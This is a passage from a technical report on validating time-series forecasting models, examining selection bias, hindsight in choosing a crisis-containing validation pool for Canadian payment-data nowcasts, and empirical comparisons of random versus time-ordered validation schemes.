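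Schneider and colleagues also examined runs that drew a new split for each configuration, so that the search could not adapt to one split. This raised the odds slightly overall, but lowered them by 23 percent when there was only one validation set and the score measured how well a model ranked the cases. The Canadian pool has too few crisis months to safely draw a new split for each configuration.

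### Uncertainty that redrawing cannot reduce

The pool is a sample of what might have happened. If its months were independent draws from an unchanging process, the pool average would have variance S²/N, no matter how many folds the forecaster drew.

The invented models A and B from earlier show how large this is. Model B's squared error is lower than A's by 51 in a crisis month and higher by 1.56 in a calm one. Over the pool, B leads by 3.57 on average. The table gives the standard deviation of that lead from each source of uncertainty:

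| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation of B's lead |
|---|---|
| Drawing, 5 folds | 1.28 |
| Drawing, 10 folds | 0.91 |
| Drawing, 50 folds | 0.41 |
| Drawing, 1,000 folds | 0.09 |
| The pool, if months were independent | 1.41 |
| The pool, if whole crises arrive at random | 5.1 |

The last row assumes that crises last 12 months and arrive at random, on average once every 123 months. The number of crises in a 123-month period then has a standard deviation of one, and each crisis moves B's lead by 12 × 52.56/123 = 5.1. About 37 percent of these periods would contain no crisis, and A would win them.

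The spread of scores across folds reflects only the noise from randomly drawing validation points. A forecaster who computes a standard error from that spread with 50 folds will get about 0.41, so B's lead will look like almost nine standard errors. But the lead is less than one standard error when measured against the randomness of the crises themselves. Reporting the spread across folds as the uncertainty of the result is therefore badly misleading, and drawing more folds makes it more so.

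### When redrawing does cause overfitting

Chapman and Desai's warning is correct if the forecaster looks at the scores before deciding whether to draw again. Suppose a favored configuration wins 10 percent of draws. If the forecaster keeps drawing until it wins, the chance of success within 20 draws is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. A report that mentions only the last draw would look like ordinary validation.

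Keeping the best-scoring seed has a similar effect. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers test AI trading systems, considers 12 configurations with five runs each. A researcher who averages each configuration's five runs chooses among 12 options, while keeping the best single run means choosing from a larger set, up to 60. Similarly, 64 configurations and 20 sets of validation draws give 1,280 scores.

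With a pool like the Canadian one, the lowest of those scores is likely to come from a draw with few crisis months. Five folds contain about 12 crisis months on average, but of 20 draws, the one with the fewest would probably contain only six or seven. A forecaster who keeps the lowest score therefore tends to select calm validation data, which the method was supposed to prevent.

A forecaster can also expand the search after seeing validation results. They might see that shallow trees scored well, add 50 more configurations with shallow trees, and report only the final list. The validation months have then influenced which configurations were tried as well as which one was chosen. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* recommends keeping a log that includes failed candidates, revisions made after seeing results, and decisions about when to stop.

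### Luck among many configurations

Even when every month of the pool counts equally, the configuration with the lowest score has probably been lucky. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 small data sets from a known process so that they could calculate true errors. They tuned a classifier on each one, adjusting its hyperparameters step by step to lower the cross-validation error. On average, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, while the cross-validation error kept falling.

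Cawley and Talbot also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard data sets. The simple version has one setting for how quickly a data point's influence fades with distance, and the flexible version has a separate setting for every predictor. The flexible version can reproduce anything the simple one does, yet on eight of the data sets it had a lower cross-validation error and a higher test error than the simple one. On one of them, its test error was 22.8 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for the simple version. They conclude that low variance in a validation score is at least as important as lack of bias.

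A short calculation shows how this luck grows with the number of configurations. Suppose J configurations are equally good, and luck lowers each one's validation error by an amount L, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any positive number λ,

exp(λ E[max L]) ≤ E[exp(λ max L)] ≤ J × exp(λ²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest term by the sum of all J terms. Taking logarithms and setting λ = √(2 ln J)/σ gives

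E[max L] ≤ σ√(2 ln J)

For J = 100, the limit is 3.03σ, which is a little too high. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) uses a closer approximation, which is σ times the (J − 0.5)/J quantile of the standard normal distribution.

| Number of configurations J | Upper limit √(2 ln J) | Closer approximation |
|---|---|---|
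| 2 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.64 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.58 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.29 |

If chance typically shifts a validation RMSE by 0.1 percentage points, the best of 100 equally good configurations will look about 0.25 percentage points better than it is. Most of this bias comes from the first few dozen configurations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 0.07 percentage points.

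The scores of real configurations are rarely independent. Gradient boosting with 900 trees makes nearly the same errors as gradient boosting with 1,000, so chance mostly moves their scores together. If the correlation between scores is 0.9, the figures in the table shrink to about a third. Luck shared by all the configurations, such as a pool that is easy to predict, doesn't affect which one is chosen.

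### Measurements on time series

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) measures the effect on simulated series in which nothing is predictable. For each series, it selects the configuration with the strongest apparent skill in one part of the data, then evaluates that configuration on a separate part, moving forward in time. The selected configuration's apparent skill grew in line with √(ln J), where J is the number of configurations tried. Its skill on the separate data stayed at the level expected of any fixed configuration. With 1,000 configurations, the median ratio of apparent skill to skill on the separate data was 5.12.

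A long search can still be worthwhile when there are real improvements to find. In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose and revise Bitcoin trading strategies, then selected the best of 335 on data from 2024. The selected strategy made a simulated profit of $1.85 million, compared with $83,000 for the starting strategy. They used the √(2 ln J) limit to calculate how much profit luck alone could have produced, which works out at about $141,000. That figure is probably too low, because a strategy that takes larger positions will also have more variable profits.

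The test data from January to October 2025 are more convincing because they played no part in the selection. Over that period, the strategy made $724,000, against $47,000 for the starting strategy. Its daily profit and its daily gain over the starting strategy were both about half their 2024 levels, so some of the validation result may have been luck. But luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain in the test period.

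An overly optimistic validation score does not harm the forecasts if the chosen configuration is still close to the best. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested ten validation methods on 3,111 series with 50 models to choose from. The methods picked the model that later proved best only 7 to 10 percent of the time, but the chosen model's RMSE was typically just 0.28 to 0.58 percent higher than the best model's. The gap rose to between 1.2 and 2.3 percent for series with fewer than 1,000 observations, a group that would include the Canadian record, which has 166 months.

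In a simulation with 100 candidates, McLatchie and Vehtari found that the selected candidate's score could be much too good even though it predicted almost as well as the best one available. Schneider and colleagues, however, found that among tuning runs that achieved a noticeable improvement at some point, about 60 percent kept all of it and about 10 percent ended with a configuration worse than the one they started with.

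According to *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), this kind of bias builds up mainly while the candidates are close together and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead. On the Canadian data, no candidate may ever gain a clear lead, because so few months help distinguish a good crisis model from a bad one.

### How much one crisis can show

*Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) adapts the formula to this problem, estimating that chance makes the best of J candidates look better by roughly σ√(2 ln J / T_eff). Here σ refers to a single validation point, and T_eff is the effective number of independent points. T_eff can be much smaller than the number of predictions, because errors are correlated over time and alike within each period of similar conditions.

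For the crisis months, a standard formula shows how much smaller. Suppose that errors in any two months of the same crisis have correlation ρ, because both depend on what caused that crisis and how governments responded. Then m crisis months are worth m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones:

| Correlation ρ | 2 crisis months | 12 crisis months | Unlimited crisis months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
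| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The correlation is probably high in the Canadian data because year-over-year growth figures for neighboring months overlap heavily. A model that misses December 2008 will probably miss January 2009 in the same direction. If the correlation were 0.8, all 12 crisis months together would provide little more information than one independent month. A forecaster can't measure the correlation from this record because that would require several crises.

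Drawing two or three months of 2008 into each of five folds therefore tests a configuration on the same crisis five times. Suppose configuration P uses automated transfers as a predictor and configuration Q leaves them out. Transfers fell with the economy in 2008, so P's growth forecasts might be off by 1 point in each crisis month and Q's by 3. Every crisis month in every fold then counts in P's favor.

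In 2020 transfers rose instead, so P's forecasts would be much too high. P might miss by 12 points and Q by 7. Redrawing the validation points from 2008 to 2018 could not have revealed this, however many times it was done.

Refitting every month offers some protection because the models can learn the new relation, but the number of payment series stays the same. The tuned gradient boosting model still beat the benchmark by 34 percent during the pandemic, so any series that worsened its predictions did not cancel the benefit of the others.

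### Choosing the pool with hindsight

Chapman and Desai say they chose the pool's dates to include the 2008 crisis. They wanted crisis months in the validation sets because the test set contained the pandemic, a reason that nobody choosing a model at the end of 2018 could have had.

Knowledge that a crisis was coming influenced the choice of validation data, but that knowledge was not available at the forecast origin. This is leakage by the field's definition, even though no figures from 2019 or 2020 enter the validation scores. The test error therefore shows how the method performs for someone who knows that a crisis is coming.

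How much this helped depends on the configurations. Comparing average squared errors on the pool, which has a 10 percent crisis share, favors the configuration that would do best if the next 24 months also had a 10 percent crisis share. A crisis as long as the pandemic period, ten months, would make up 42 percent of those months. Using the pool is therefore equivalent to assuming a 0.098/0.417 = 23 percent chance of such a crisis.

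Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2018 had put that chance at 10 percent, which implies an expected crisis share of about 4 percent. Hindsight would have changed the forecaster's choice only for pairs of configurations whose break-even share p* lies between 4 and 10 percent. For models A and B, p* is about 3 percent, so the forecaster would have chosen B with or without hindsight.

The same problem can occur with ordinary time-ordered validation. *Data-Driven Duration Management* (2026) forecasts bond yields from December 2014 to February 2025. Its validation period, 2005 to 2014, was "deliberately selected" because it had the same variety of market conditions as the test period. That reason depends on knowing what happened after 2014, although a forecaster at the time might well have chosen the same ten years because they were the most recent.

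Looking at test results while designing a study is another form of hindsight. Chapman and Desai mention that giving elastic net all the predictors did not improve its out-of-sample performance. They also focus on gradient boosting because it performed most consistently of the five machine-learning methods in the test period. If they made both decisions using the same 24 months, the final model's test error is slightly too low, for the same reason that a winning validation score is too good.

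### The pool as a standing policy

A forecaster could defend the pool on the grounds that crises recur, so the validation data should always include the latest one. A forecaster could have adopted this rule in 2018 without knowing about the 2020 pandemic.

This is a good reply only if the forecaster writes down a rule before the test period starts. The rule should specify what counts as a crisis, where the pool begins, how many folds to draw, how to combine their scores, and what to do once the record contains two crises. The forecaster should apply it at regular dates, including before periods that turned out to be calm, and report all the results.

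The Canadian data would allow this. If the pool always starts in October 2008 and ends just before the test period, four successive rounds look like this:

| Test period | Months in the pool | Crisis share of the pool | Implied chance of a ten-month crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 51 | 24% | 56% |
| 2015–2016 | 75 | 16% | 38% |
| 2017–2018 | 99 | 12% | 29% |
| 2019–2020 | 123 | 10% | 23% |

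None of the first three test periods contained a crisis on the scale of 2008. With models A and B, the rule would have raised the mean squared error by 1.56 in each of those periods and lowered it by about 20 in the last, an average reduction of 3.9. Chapman and Desai report results only for 2019–2020, the period in which the rule could help most.

The table also shows that, under this rule, the pool gives less weight to a crisis the longer the economy goes without one. That has no obvious justification if the chance of a crisis is the same every year, and if long expansions end badly, the weight should increase instead. Requiring a fixed number of crisis months in each fold would avoid this flaw.

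### Checks a user can run

The easiest check is to repeat the selection with many random seeds. The forecaster should set the number of seeds beforehand, say 1,000, and base the final choice on the average over all of them. The individual results still show how much a choice based on only five folds depends on the random draw.

The forecaster can next check how often each configuration wins across draws. If one wins 95 percent of the time, the choice hardly depends on the draw. If ten similar configurations share the wins, the forecaster will probably lose little by taking the simplest, or by averaging their forecasts, as Cawley and Talbot also suggest. But a win rate is not the probability that a configuration is best. Model B wins in more than 99 percent of draws from this pool, and all of those wins depend on the same crisis.

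The forecaster can test how much depends on this by leaving the crisis months out of the scoring while keeping them in the training data. If the same configuration still wins, hindsight about the pool is not a concern. If the winner changes, as it does for A and B, the choice depends on how likely another crisis is and how much it will resemble 2008. The forecaster can also remove a few crisis months at a time. B keeps its lead in average squared error with any four of the 12, so its win doesn't depend on one odd month. A lead that disappears when one month is removed should count as a tie.

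The last check is a test on data that did not influence any decision. Li recommends using data strictly later than everything used for tuning. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) follows this approach, freezing the hyperparameters before a new test period begins. It notes that the gap between validation and test accuracy is usually small if the search is modest and the data undergo no major structural change. A crisis may well be such a change, so a small gap in calm years is weak evidence that the gap will be small in a crisis.

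Choosing a model by its test score defeats the purpose of holding out test data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found significant overfitting on every benchmark it examined. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 data sets, picking the best of five configurations by test score raised the result by 0.022, and picking the best of ten raised it by 0.040. Guessing gets 0.5 on this scale and a perfect model gets 1. Part of the increase is probably a real improvement, since the comparison was with a configuration picked at random.

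For the Canadian nowcasts, 2019 and 2020 are no longer an untouched test, because the method was designed with those years in mind. Later months could be used instead, but Lynx replaced the large-value payment system in September 2021, so a forecaster would first have to decide how to join the old and new payment series, and do so before looking at any test errors.

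## Experiments comparing random and time-ordered validation

Researchers have compared time-ordered validation with three kinds of random validation. Shuffled k-fold cross-validation draws the validation points at random and includes later observations in the training data. Repeated holdout picks the forecast origin at random but trains the model only on earlier data. In a random split of a timestamped table, the rows are separate cases, such as loan applications, and the split also decides which rows the final model trains on. None of these methods is the randomized expanding window, and a good result for one method is not automatically evidence for another.

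### Simulated series that change

Schnaubelt tested how well eight validation schemes estimate a model's future error. Each of 1,000 repetitions generated a new series of 10,000 observations, in which each value depends on up to five previous ones. Schnaubelt trained a model on the first 8,000 observations and measured its true error on the last 2,000. Each scheme estimated that error using only the first 8,000. The error was the share of the target's variance that the predictions fail to explain, so always predicting the average gives an error of 100 percent.

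Some series were stable. In others, one feature changed over time: the mean, the coefficients that link each value to earlier ones, or the variance of the noise. The table shows how far the estimates typically were from the true error for linear regression, in percentage points. (These are square roots of the mean squared differences that Schnaubelt reports.)

| Behavior of the series | Shuffled k-fold | K-fold with unbroken blocks | Expanding window | Rolling origin, all later data | Last 10 percent |
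|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean jumps | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients jump | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Coefficients follow a wave | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Noise variance shrinks | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Shuffled k-fold was slightly more accurate than the other schemes on stable series, and it was close to the best when the coefficients followed a wave. It was the worst of the eight when the mean or the coefficients drifted or jumped. Random forests and neural networks gave similar results. When the models predicted only whether the series would rise or fall, the gaps between schemes were smaller and shuffled k-fold was not always the worst.

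Part of the 16-point miss for a jumping mean probably comes from the error measure. A shuffled validation set is spread over all 8,000 observations, so the jumps add to its variance. A model that uses the previous five values can explain most of that extra variance, which makes the unexplained share smaller. Shuffled k-fold understated the error by 10.2 points on average in these series, compared with 1.1 points for the expanding window. The extra variance would matter much less for choosing between models, because every model's score is divided by the same variance.

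### Bias from change and estimation error

To explain the results, Schnaubelt derives an approximation for a series in which each value depends only on the one before it. Let φₜ be the coefficient in the middle of the training period and φᵥ the coefficient at the validation point. The series has T observations, and the model trains on a fraction b of them. The share of variance that the model explains, R², is then roughly

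R² ≈ φᵥ² − (φᵥ − φₜ + b²μ/24)² − (1 − φₜ²)/(bT)

The first term is the highest R² a model of this form could reach at the validation point. The second is the bias from change, which arises because the model learned the coefficient of an earlier period. This term includes a correction, μ, for changes in the process within the training period. The last term is estimation error, which shrinks as the number of training observations, bT, grows.

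If the coefficient was 0.6 in the training period and is 0.5 at the validation point, the best possible R² is 0.25, ignoring μ. The change in the coefficient lowers the R² achieved by 0.01. Estimation error lowers it by another 0.01 with 64 training observations, but by only 0.0001 with 6,400. In a short series, more training data can therefore help as much as recent data, while in a long series nearly all the loss in R² comes from the change.

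Schnaubelt's simulations fit this trade-off. When the coefficients shrank by 10 percent over the series, k-fold gave the best estimates for series of fewer than about 2,000 observations, particularly when the folds were unbroken blocks. Time-ordered schemes did better on longer series. With the length fixed at 10,000 observations, k-fold and time-ordered schemes with several folds performed about equally well when the coefficients shrank by less than about 6 percent. Between 6 and 18 percent, time-ordered schemes with several folds were the most accurate. Above 18 percent, validating only on the last 10 percent of the data worked best.

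The Canadian record has 166 months, while the shortest series in these simulations had 250 observations. Its length alone would make it a candidate for k-fold, but the coefficient in the simulations shrinks slowly, which is a poor model of a financial crisis.

The first term of the formula also matters, because a series can become harder to predict. Suppose past values explain 30 percent of the variance at the start of a series whose coefficients shrink by 10 percent. At a fraction u of the way through, the best R² is 0.30 × (1 − 0.1u)². The test data are centered at u = 0.90, where this gives 24.8 percent. Older validation points are easier to predict, so they understate the future error:

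| Scheme | Center of the validation data (u) | Understatement implied by the first term | Understatement in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled k-fold | 0.40 | 2.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Expanding window | 0.56 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Last 10 percent | 0.76 | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |

The starting value of 30 percent is an assumption, but the match is close enough to suggest that most of the bias here comes from the age of the validation points and not from training on later data. Drawing validation dates at random from the expanding window's validation period would not reduce the bias, because the random dates would be just as old on average.

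### Stock returns

Schnaubelt repeated the comparison on shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1990 to 2015. Each of 1,000 repetitions took a random stretch of about five years and 250 random stocks. The models used a stock's past returns over periods of up to 240 days to predict whether it would beat that day's median return. All the schemes were too optimistic on average. The table shows by how many percentage points they understated the share of wrong predictions:

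| Model | Shuffled k-fold | K-fold with unbroken blocks | Expanding window | Rolling origin, all later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Neural network | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

These amounts are large for stock prediction. Models of this kind are typically right about 54 percent of the time, only 4 points better than guessing.

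The differences between the rows matter more for choosing a model. Shuffled k-fold favors the random forest over logistic regression by 0.39 points, compared with only 0.03 for the expanding window. Keeping the blocks unbroken removes more than half of the random forest's bias, which suggests that much of that bias came from training on neighboring days, as in Li's simulation with overlapping returns.

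### Random forecast origins on real series

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 validation methods on 62 real series, including water consumption, bicycle rentals, air quality, river flows and stock prices. The series have between 949 and 3,000 values, recorded daily or more often. The method that gave the best estimates of future error on average was repeated holdout, which works as follows:

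1. Set aside the last 30 percent of the series to measure the model's true error.
2. In the remaining data, pick a forecast origin at random, leaving enough data on both sides.
3. Train the model on the 60 percent of these data that come just before the origin.
4. Predict the 10 percent that come just after it.
5. Repeat this for ten random origins and average the errors.

The first step leaves 1,000 observations. Each run trains on 600 of them and predicts the next 100, so the origin must lie between observations 600 and 900, and every prediction falls in the last 400.

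The randomized expanding window and repeated holdout both use random dates and train only on earlier data. The randomized expanding window draws 24 separate months and fits a new model for each, while repeated holdout draws a single date, fits one model and validates it on a continuous stretch. Repeated holdout also uses a training window of fixed length, so it is a rolling window with random origins.

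These differences would matter a great deal for the Canadian data. Repeated holdout would train each model on about 100 of the 166 months and validate it on the next 17. The earliest possible origin would be around June 2013, so no validation set could include the 2008 crisis, however many origins the forecaster drew.

Cerqueira and colleagues used a statistical test to divide the series into 31 stationary and 31 non-stationary ones. On the stationary series, shuffled k-fold had the best average rank, followed by repeated holdout. On the non-stationary series, shuffled k-fold was among the worst methods. The two best were repeated holdout and ordinary holdout, which validates once on the last 30 percent of the available data. K-fold methods tended to underestimate future error, while time-ordered methods tended to overestimate it. These results come from a rule-based regression model, but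 LASSO and a random forest led to similar conclusions.

It is unclear whether the random origins explain why repeated holdout did well. Ordinary holdout, which has no randomness, also ranked near the top. The expanding window began by training on only a tenth of the available data, while repeated holdout always trained on 60 percent. A model trained on a tenth of the data will usually have larger errors than the final model, which would explain why the expanding window overstated the future error. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of randomness because none of the 11 methods that Cerqueira and colleagues compared used evenly spaced origins while also training on 60 percent of the data.

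Average ranks also show how often a method came out ahead, but not by how much. The series come from many fields, but most of the hourly ones cover about a year or less, and some cover only two months, so they are unlikely to contain anything like a recession followed by ten years of growth.

### Error estimates under steady drift

Validating in time order does not guarantee a good error estimate when conditions keep moving in the same direction. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) simulated data over ten equal "seasons", using the first eight for training and validation and the last two as future data. The averages of three predictors, the level of the target and the variance of the noise could change steadily over time. Hornung and colleagues varied the strength of this drift and tested linear models and random forests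 with 100 to 3,000 training observations.

One study compared shuffled 8-fold cross-validation, an expanding window that moved forward one season at a time, and a single validation on the eighth season after training on the first seven. The first two methods underestimated the error in most settings. Validating on the eighth season gave mostly unbiased estimates of the error just after that season, but the true error then rose quickly.

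A simple example shows why the expanding window can be too optimistic even though it never trains on later data. Suppose the level of the target rises by one unit per season and the model predicts the average of its training data. Drift then adds the squared distance between the prediction and the current level to the model's squared error. After eight seasons, the model predicts the level at the middle of those seasons, so it is already four units too low, and drift adds 4² = 16. The same calculation gives:

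| Validation method or date | Squared error caused by drift |
|---|---|
| Shuffled k-fold | 5.3 |
| Expanding window, seasons 2 to 8 | 7.3 |
| Last season | 16.1 |
| Last season, with a one-season gap before it | 20.3 |
| True error just after season 8 | 16.0 |
| True error in the middle of season 9 | 20.3 |
| True error at the end of season 10 | 36.0 |

The expanding window averages over early folds in which the model was only slightly out of date. In season 2, for example, its training data were one season old on average, whereas the final model's training data are four seasons old on average when the forecaster uses it. Leaving a one-season gap before the validation data simulates using the model a season later, and Hornung and colleagues found that this often gave realistic estimates for that period.

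When only the predictors drifted, shuffled k-fold underestimated the error for random forests but not for linear models. The true relation was linear, so linear models could extrapolate it beyond the training data, which random forests cannot do. With little or no drift, the expanding window overestimated the error because its first models had so little training data.

Validating on one season also makes the estimate noisier, especially with few observations. Hornung and colleagues still recommend it under drift because the bias of the other two methods was much larger. That advice suits a drift that continues in the same direction, but it would be bad for a forecaster in 2018 worried about another crisis, since the last part of the Canadian data was calm.

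### Choosing a model is a different task

The experiments above measure how closely a validation score matches future error, but a forecaster choosing a model needs only the correct ranking. Suppose two models have true errors of 1.0 and 1.1. Validation estimates of 0.7 and 0.8 are far too low but still rank the models correctly, whereas estimates of 1.06 and 1.04 are much closer to the true errors but reverse the ranking.

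Schnaubelt suggests that low variance matters more than low bias when choosing a model. But Schnaubelt measured how much one model's score varies across many simulated series, and some of that variation comes from chance that affects all models. Choosing between two models depends on the variance of the difference between their scores, which Schnaubelt did not measure.

The 2021 study by Cerqueira and colleagues tested the choice directly. The table breaks down by validation method the typical excess of the chosen model's RMSE over that of the best available model:

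| Validation method | All 3,111 series | The 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding window in blocks | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| K-fold with unbroken blocks | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Shuffled k-fold | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Repeated holdout | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Last 30 percent | 0.58% | 2.25% |

Apart from the last row, the methods are nearly tied. The excess varied far more between series than between methods. For most methods, the excess for the middle half of the short series spanned about 3 percentage points. Every method also chose badly on some series.

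This ranking is quite different from the one in the 2019 study. Repeated holdout gave the best error estimates in that study, and ordinary holdout also estimated errors well. In this one, repeated holdout was slightly worse than shuffled k-fold at choosing models, and ordinary holdout was clearly the worst. Some of the reversal may come from the different series and models the two studies used. But a single recent validation period can easily give a roughly correct level of error and still favor one model over another by luck. Averaging over ten periods reduces the effect of luck.

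Shuffled k-fold did well in the study, but all 50 models were purely autoregressive, the case in which k-fold can be valid. The result does not show that k-fold is safe for other models, such as the Canadian ones, which are not purely autoregressive.

Cerqueira and colleagues also tried replacing average errors with average ranks, so that a very large error in one fold could not dominate. The results were about the same overall. With five consecutive Canadian blocks, however, the earlier models A and B would have average ranks of 1.2 and 1.8, because A has the lower error in all four calm blocks. The crisis block counts for only one fifth of the average rank, no matter how large A's crisis errors are.

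Another variant dropped the first 40 percent of the expanding window's folds, where the models have the least training data. On short series, it did as well as the full version when the forecaster averaged errors and better when they averaged ranks. In the Canadian layout, this variant would remove the first two blocks, which contain the whole 2008 crisis.

### Random splits of timestamped tables

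A surprising result in favor of random validation comes from TabReD, a benchmark of tabular data that Rubachev and colleagues published in 2025. It has eight data sets with timestamped rows, each containing between about 28,000 and 424,000 rows. The tasks include predicting loan defaults, house prices, grocery delivery times and temperatures. The benchmark's standard split is in time order, with the oldest rows used for training, later ones for validation and the newest for testing.

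In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the same test rows but randomly split the earlier rows into training and validation sets. Average test performance across 11 methods improved by 2.17 percent. Improvement means a lower RMSE for numerical targets and a better ranking of cases by predicted probability for yes-or-no outcomes.

The split changes the training data as well as the validation data, so this result alone doesn't show that random validation chooses better models. Researchers often use the validation error to decide when to stop training a neural network, so the validation rows have to stay out of the training set. The model that makes the test predictions therefore never trains on the most recent rows with TabReD's split, but trains on most of them with a random split.

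Cai and Ye call the distance between the training data and the test period the training lag. Their other explanation is validation bias. In the standard split, the validation rows come soon after the training rows, while the test rows come later, so validation measures performance under a smaller shift than the model will face. To separate the two effects, they ran further experiments with three neural-network methods:

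| Change to the split | What stayed the same | Average change in test performance |
|---|---|---|
| Train on rows closer to the test period | Validation and test rows | +1.62% |
| Validate at a distance from the training rows closer to that of the test rows | Training and test rows | +0.59% |
| Validate on rows from before the training period instead of after it | Training lag and validation bias | −0.91% |

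The training lag had almost three times the effect of validation bias. The lag would disappear if the forecaster first chose the hyperparameters and training length, then refitted the model on all the rows before the test period.

The results behind these averages also vary widely between data sets. Nearly all of the 1.62 percent comes from two of the eight, house prices and the use of shopping offers, and the gains and losses on the other six almost cancel out. When ModernNCA, a method that predicts from similar training cases, trained on more recent rows, its error fell by 14 percent for house prices but rose slightly for temperatures.

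Based on these experiments, Cai and Ye propose a split that trains on the rows closest to the test period and validates on older ones. The time gap between the training and validation rows is similar to the gap between the training and test rows. This split improved average performance by 2.18 percent over TabReD's split, practically the same improvement as the random split gave. It uses the dates but reverses the order of forecasting, because the model learns from later rows and is validated on earlier ones. Cai and Ye justify this by arguing that the data change by a similar amount over a given time gap in both directions. That may be reasonable for a steady trend or a weekly cycle, but much less so for a crisis that has happened only once.

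The two splits differed more in how stable the results were. Compared with TabReD's split, the standard deviation of test scores rose by 17 percent on average with Cai and Ye's split and by 154 percent with random splits. These figures are not fully comparable, because the one for random splits combines three different splits with 15 random seeds each, while the others use one fixed split and vary only the seed. The variation between random splits still matters to a forecaster, who would have to rely on one of them without knowing whether it was a good one.

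The percentage increases are also relative to very small standard deviations. For LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting, random splits raised the standard deviation by 616 percent on average, compared with 2 percent for a basic neural network. On the loan data, LightGBM's standard deviation rose from 0.0004 to 0.0081, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Random splits also lowered its average score from 0.858 to 0.833.

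Little of this applies to the Canadian nowcasts, because Chapman and Desai refit the chosen configuration every month on all earlier data, whichever scheme they used to choose it. Neither scheme has a training lag, so the larger of the two effects that Cai and Ye measured, which came from removing that lag, is absent. Validation bias could still matter, but random draws from a pool are not designed to match the age of the training data in the test period.

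### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the kind of shift. Late validation periods tended to give better error estimates when a change persisted, while k-fold, which validates on every period, tended to do better when conditions were stable or partly came back. Schnaubelt's wave is the closest of these simulations to a recurring shift, but it does not closely resemble a business cycle. As Schnaubelt writes the formula, the wave completes less than one full cycle over the series, so earlier conditions return only in part. It also changes smoothly, whereas the Canadian pool has about a year of crisis and nine years of ordinary growth.

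Real data can contain both persistent and recurring shifts, as the Canadian data do. A forecaster can try to correct for a permanent change, as Chapman and Desai did, or weight the folds differently, instead of relying on one choice of validation dates to handle both kinds of shift.

How much the bias matters also depends on what the score is used for. A bank that needs to know how large its forecasting errors will be next year should worry about the biases that Schnaubelt and Hornung et al. found. A forecaster choosing among 64 configurations can ignore any bias they all share. But the bias can't be assumed to be the same for every model, since shuffling the stock data improved the random forest's score much more than logistic regression's.

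The closest evidence on choosing models using random validation dates and earlier training data is the 2021 comparison by Cerqueira and colleagues. Repeated holdout, which uses this method, was slightly worse than the expanding window over all the series and about equal on the short ones, so the comparison gives no sign that random dates improve model choice in general. It also changed the length of the training window and did not examine series with rare crises separately, so it does not show whether random dates help in the case that Chapman and Desai had in mind.

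## Other ways to make validation data resemble the period ahead

Drawing validation months at random gives every month in the pool the same weight on average. A forecaster who thinks that some months resemble the period ahead more than others can give those months more weight. If eₜ(c) is the error of configuration c in month t, a weighted score is

S(c) = Σ wₜ × eₜ(c)²

where the weights wₜ add up to 1. The difficulty is choosing the weights without knowing what is coming.

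### Weighting folds by age

If conditions drift steadily, the newest months are probably the best guide. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, studies a rolling-window version of this idea. Each fold trains on h consecutive periods and validates on the period or periods that follow. The forecaster multiplies fold k's error by a weight wₖ, fixed before looking at the data, and adds up the results. With K folds, the weights can follow a one-parameter rule:

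wₖ = ρᴷ⁻ᵏ / (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᴷ⁻¹)

Setting ρ = 1 weights all folds equally, and setting ρ = 0 uses only the newest fold. A half-life rule, ρ = 2^(−1/h), falls between these and halves a fold's weight for every h periods of age.

Baranovski derives an upper limit on how much worse the selected configuration can be than the best one available, if both were fitted to unlimited data from the final training window. Simplified, the limit is

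excess error ≤ Σ wₖDₖ + G × √(Σ wₖ²)

Dₖ covers the drift between fold k and the period of use, along with the error from fitting fold k's model to limited data. Drift is larger for older folds, up to a cap, so moving weight to recent folds reduces the first sum. G measures validation noise. It rises slowly with the number of configurations and falls with the number of observations in each validation period. The square root ranges from 1/√K, when the weights are equal, to 1, when one fold has all the weight. With 100 folds, relying only on the newest one therefore makes the noise term ten times as large as it is with equal weights.

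The limit is useful only for comparing weights. In Baranovski's applications, the noise terms alone are about 200 times the actual excess error. The derivation also assumes independent observations, so it does not apply to most economic series.

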